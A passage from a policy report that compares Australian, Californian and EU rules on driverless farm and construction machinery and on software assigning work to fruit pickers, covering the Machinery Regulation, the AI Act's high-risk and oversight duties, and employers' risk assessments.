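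This makes it much easier to reallocate work. An Australian grower who wants a driverless tractor to work near a person can assess that job and add precautions, whereas a Californian grower would need a variance. The protection depends on how well the grower does the assessment and whether anyone repeats it when the crew changes. This is fairly easy on a large grain farm with two employees and a field several kilometres wide. It is harder on a Californian vegetable farm with a labour contractor's crew in one block and a driverless tractor in the next, because there are more people to account for and less space between them and the tractor.

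A voluntary code also doesn't produce evidence by itself. The Californian staff found no binding safety rules anywhere specific to self-propelled autonomous farm equipment, so no other country has test results ready for the Board to adopt. California could adopt Australia's farm-by-farm assessment and make reporting of encounters and near misses compulsory, at least for machines that work around people. This would give growers permission to start while providing the data the Board has asked for since 2019.

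## European law on autonomous machinery and on software that assigns work

European Union law lets a driverless machine work near people if the machine can detect them, whereas California's rule requires an operator at the controls. The main law for these machines is the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, covers some of the software that assigns work to people. As of early December 2026, the main requirements described here have not yet taken effect.

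### When the rules start to apply

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the first printed version gave 14 January because of a miscalculation. Before the regulation applies, manufacturers must follow the 2006 directive. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, from the German accident insurers (DGUV), notes that manufacturers have no transitional phase in which they can choose between the two.

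The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) came into force and postponed them. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready in time.

| Rules | Start date |
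|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk software for managing workers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

The 2026 law also took machinery out of most of the AI Act, as the last row reflects. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

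A supplier that puts an allocation program on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards. Neither the supplier nor a private farm that uses the program takes on the high-risk duties unless the program's design changes significantly. Pickers could therefore work under such a program for years without the protections described below.

### What a supervisor must be able to see and do

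The Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with an autonomous mode, in which it performs all its essential safety functions within its travel and working area without an operator's constant involvement. A remotely controlled excavator does not qualify because a person guides its movements.

Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function, a remote link to the person responsible for watching it. The requirements are quite specific:

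- The supervisor gets a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
- The machine alerts the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention, including impending ones.
- The supervisor can stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, but nothing else.
- These actions are possible only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices work.
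- The machine cannot operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

Taken literally, the fourth requirement would disable the remote stop when a camera fails, which is when a supervisor might need it most. Other provisions reduce this danger. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself even while following a supervisor's order, a lost connection must not create a hazardous situation, and any emergency stop must always work.

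The supervisor can use this function to halt a tray carrier but not to send it to another row. New assignments usually come from the planning software, and the Regulation does not require anyone to be looking at the row when one arrives. Under a more general rule in the Regulation, machines in automatic mode may restart or change their operating conditions without human intervention only if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. A move to a row full of pickers could count as such a change, but the Regulation does not mention task allocation.

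The European rules do not limit how many machines one person may supervise. The person who watches eight orchard sprayers on a laptop in California would need a complete view of all eight under these rules. Manufacturers must also avoid designs in which monitoring "requires lengthy concentration", which favours alerts over a wall of video screens.

### Areas shared with people

A manufacturer can protect people from a moving autonomous machine by confining it to an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or by fitting it with devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. The manufacturer must do both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed.

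The Naruse Dam is close to the first arrangement, while strawberry carriers need the second. The Lompoc carrier had no listed sensor for detecting people, so a manufacturer could not rely on its design in Europe.

The Regulation does not state how often a detector may miss someone, so manufacturers will look to technical standards for such a figure. The machine's instructions must describe its danger zones and the areas where it is meant to travel and work. A farm can compare these descriptions with a proposed assignment, as in the checks for the burst pipe in the section on fruit pickers.

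Manufacturers must also reduce stress and fatigue, partly by avoiding a work rate that the machine determines. This could matter to a picker whose next robot is always waiting. But the rule protects "operators", a term that covers people who operate, clean, adjust or repair a machine. That arguably includes a picker who presses a button to send a carrier away, but probably not one who only works beside it.

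### Safety components that learn

Some safety components need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated for this work. These include components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that perform safety functions. An assessment is also required when a manufacturer builds such a system into its own machine, but the assessment covers only that system.

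| How the machine detects people | Outside assessment because it learns? |
|---|---|
| A laser scanner stops it when anything comes within a fixed distance | No |
| A camera system learned from images before sale and no longer changes | Unclear |
| A camera system keeps learning in the field | Yes |

The middle row matters most because many detectors stop learning before sale. The Regulation's recitals, which explain its reasons, exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving", and that describes the finished detector fairly well. But the recitals also justify outside assessment because learning systems depend on data and are opaque, which is just as true of a detector that has stopped learning. Reading the Regulation to require outside assessment of these detectors would protect workers better, since a fixed detector can still miss a crouching picker.

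A machine that keeps learning must also not act beyond its defined task and movement space, or change its own settings in a way that could create a hazardous situation. For example, a carrier could learn a smoother route along a row, but not to pass closer to people than its safety limits allow.

### Tractors and converted machines

The Machinery Regulation excludes farm and forestry tractors that fall under Regulation 167/2013, which requires a national authority to approve each type of tractor before sale. That regulation defines a tractor as a vehicle built mainly for its pulling power, with at least two axles and a design speed of at least 6 km/h. Machinery mounted on a tractor, such as a sprayer, still comes under the Machinery Regulation.

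A carrier built only to transport trays counts as machinery, so the rules on supervision and detecting people apply to it. A driverless tractor pulling a trailer of trays may be exempt from those rules, although it is heavier and could do more harm. If it is exempt, its safety depends on the employer and on approval rules written for tractors with drivers.

Construction machines have no similar exclusion. A contractor that converts an ordinary excavator to run without a driver may be making a "substantial modification", which is a change the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, requiring certain new protective measures. If so, the contractor has to assess the converted machine as a manufacturer would.

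### When software that assigns work is high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Under employment, it includes systems intended "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" and systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

The Act applies only to software that counts as AI, which it defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. Its recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people. This might exclude Harman and Sklar's harvest planner, which divides the expected yield by the pickers' combined speed. However, a planner can count as AI without learning. The 2026 law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists systems based on search and optimisation among its types of AI.

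A supplier can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares information for a manager's decision. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people, such as a planner that rates each picker's speed. Under EU data protection law, profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work.

### Oversight, records and information for workers

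The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These powers go further than those of a machine's supervisor, because the overseer can change an assignment as well as stop a robot. However, the Act lets software assign work without anyone approving each assignment beforehand, as long as a person can step in. It sets no deadline for that intervention. The experiments in the earlier section give reasons to doubt that a busy foreman would notice a bad assignment in time.

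Employers must tell the affected workers and their representatives about a high-risk system before using it at work. Workers can also ask for an explanation of a decision based on the system's output if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A picker who gets the steepest rows all season has a better case than one sent to a poor row one morning, who may not qualify.

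The two laws require different records.

| Record | Minimum time kept |
|---|---|
| Automatic log of a high-risk allocation system | six months |
| Data on safety decisions by an autonomous machine's safety software | one year |
| Log of interventions and versions of a machine's safety software | five years after each upload |

An investigator who starts work eight months after an accident might learn what the robot detected but not why the software had sent it there. The robot's data are meant only for national authorities that need to check whether it meets the rules. The Regulation therefore does not create the shared records of near misses that researchers want in California.

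### Two ways to assign the rows

Suppose a strawberry farm's software measures how fast each picker works, then sends the fast pickers to the rows with the most fruit and gives them more robots. If it counts as AI, a new system of this kind would almost certainly be high-risk under the EU AI Act from December 2027, because it evaluates workers' performance and assigns tasks based on individual behaviour, in this case speed. The exception to high-risk classification would not apply because the software profiles the pickers.

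Now the farm changes one feature, so that the software sends each picker to the nearest unpicked row and each robot to the nearest full tray, without using anyone's speed. Location is neither behaviour nor a personal trait, so the system is probably not high-risk. If so, the duties on oversight, logs and informing workers under this part of the Act do not apply.

The answer could change again with small details.

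| Variation | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The software also ranks pickers by trays per hour | High-risk, because it evaluates performance |
| It predicts each picker's position from their past speed | Unclear, because location now depends on behaviour |
| It uses speed only to send robots, and never gives people a task | Unclear, because the tasks go to machines |

The last variation is hard to judge. When the Lompoc system used a picker's speed to reject a request for a robot, it in effect assigned the carrying to a person.

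The Machinery Regulation applies to the robots in the same way whichever method the farm uses, and the danger may not change much either. Suppose pickers meet a robot once for each tray they fill. In a six-hour day, a picker who fills ten trays an hour meets a robot 60 times, while one who fills five meets it 30 times. If the robots' risk assessment assumed at most 40 meetings a day, the faster picker exceeds that number under both methods. Dropping speed from the calculation removes most of the AI Act's protection but does not reduce the number of meetings.

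### Who must show that the combination is safe

No single supplier has to show that every combination of robot, picker and row is safe.

| Who | What they must assess | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Robot manufacturer | the robot's intended use and foreseeable misuse | how the farm's software assigns people |
| Supplier of high-risk allocation software | foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights from its intended use | the robots' stopping distances and missed detections |
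| Whoever combines machines into one system | risks from interactions between the machines | who will work beside them each day |
| Employer | all risks to its workers | how the robots and software work inside |

The rule in the third row may close part of the gap. Under the Machinery Regulation, several machines count as one if someone arranges and controls them to work as a whole towards the same end. A fleet of carriers under one dispatcher might qualify. The manufacturer of the combined machine would have to assess how the individual machines affect one another, and stopping one would have to stop any others that could be dangerous if they kept going. Few growers would expect it, but a farm that connects robots from two companies for its own use could count as the manufacturer.

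The allocation software might also count as a safety component. The 2026 law excludes AI used solely to optimise performance or provide convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception would fit the Lompoc scheduler well, because its errors could lead to a collision, but less well if each robot could reliably stop by itself.

Even then, the software would be high-risk on this ground only if the machine, or the software as a product in its own right, also needed outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation defines safety components more narrowly, as separately sold parts designed or intended to perform a safety function. If a supplier markets its planner purely as a way to save time, the planner could therefore count as a safety component under one law but not the other.

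### The employer's duty to assess risks

Employers have the broadest duty, and it already applies. Directive 89/391, the EU's framework law on safety at work since 1989, requires employers to assess the risks to their workers, including those from the choice of equipment. Member states apply it through their own laws. The duty applies whether or not the machine is a tractor, and whether or not the software counts as AI.

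Several of its rules apply directly to reallocation. Employers must consider a worker's capabilities when they assign a task, provide training when someone changes jobs and adjust precautions as circumstances change. They must also consult workers about new technology. Employers that share a workplace, such as subcontractors on a building site, must coordinate.

Directive 2009/104 on work equipment requires employers to organise work so that people on foot stay out of the area where self-propelled machines operate. If the job requires people there, the employer must take measures to prevent injuries. A strawberry farm would rely on this second rule.

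For the farm in the example, the assessment should cover how many times each picker encounters a robot, whichever method assigns the rows. The farm could set a daily limit on these encounters and program the software to apply it. It will also need information from the manufacturer, such as how often the robot fails to detect a crouching person. Manufacturers must tell users about the risks that remain, but the Regulation does not specifically require them to provide this detection figure, so a farm would do well to ask for it before buying.

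Workers have a limited right to overrule an assignment. Under the 1989 directive, an employer may not penalise someone for leaving a dangerous area when the danger is serious, imminent and unavoidable. This protects a picker who runs from a robot that fails to stop, but gives much weaker support to one who refuses to work in a row because the robots there came too close the day before.

The directive does not cover a farmer who works alone or only with other self-employed people. It also does not specify how an employer should reassess risks when software changes assignments every few minutes. The most practical way to comply is probably to assess categories of assignment in advance, as described in the section on fruit pickers.

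### Manufacturers, farm machinery makers and unions

Manufacturers mostly object to the timing and to unclear wording. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry groups warned that people could interpret and apply some of the Machinery Regulation's requirements in different ways. IBF Solutions reports that the groups wanted at least 24 more months for the AI provisions. The dispute over detectors that have stopped learning suggests their objections had some merit, since a manufacturer needs to know before it finishes a design whether to book an outside assessment.

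By January 2026, CEMA, the association of European farm machinery makers, had dropped the AI provisions from the request for a delay (*Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions*, 2026). CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argued that the relevant standards would not arrive until late 2026 and that small companies would struggle with the cost.

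The July law did not change the Regulation's start date. In October, Cyprus's labour inspectorate still expected the rules to begin in January, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026), which gave the uncorrected date of 14 January.

Moving machinery out of most of the AI Act spares manufacturers from following two overlapping sets of rules. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, cautions in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes into the new requirements. For workers, the important question is whether those requirements will cover bad task assignments as well as faulty sensors.

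Unions want rules written for the workplace instead of the product. The European Trade Union Confederation called in 2022 for a directive on algorithmic systems at work, and in December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management. The EU already has such rules for platform work, such as app-based delivery, where platforms must assess how their automated systems affect workers' safety and may not use them to put undue pressure on workers. A similar rule for farms and building sites would cover the strawberry software whether it used a picker's speed or only their location.
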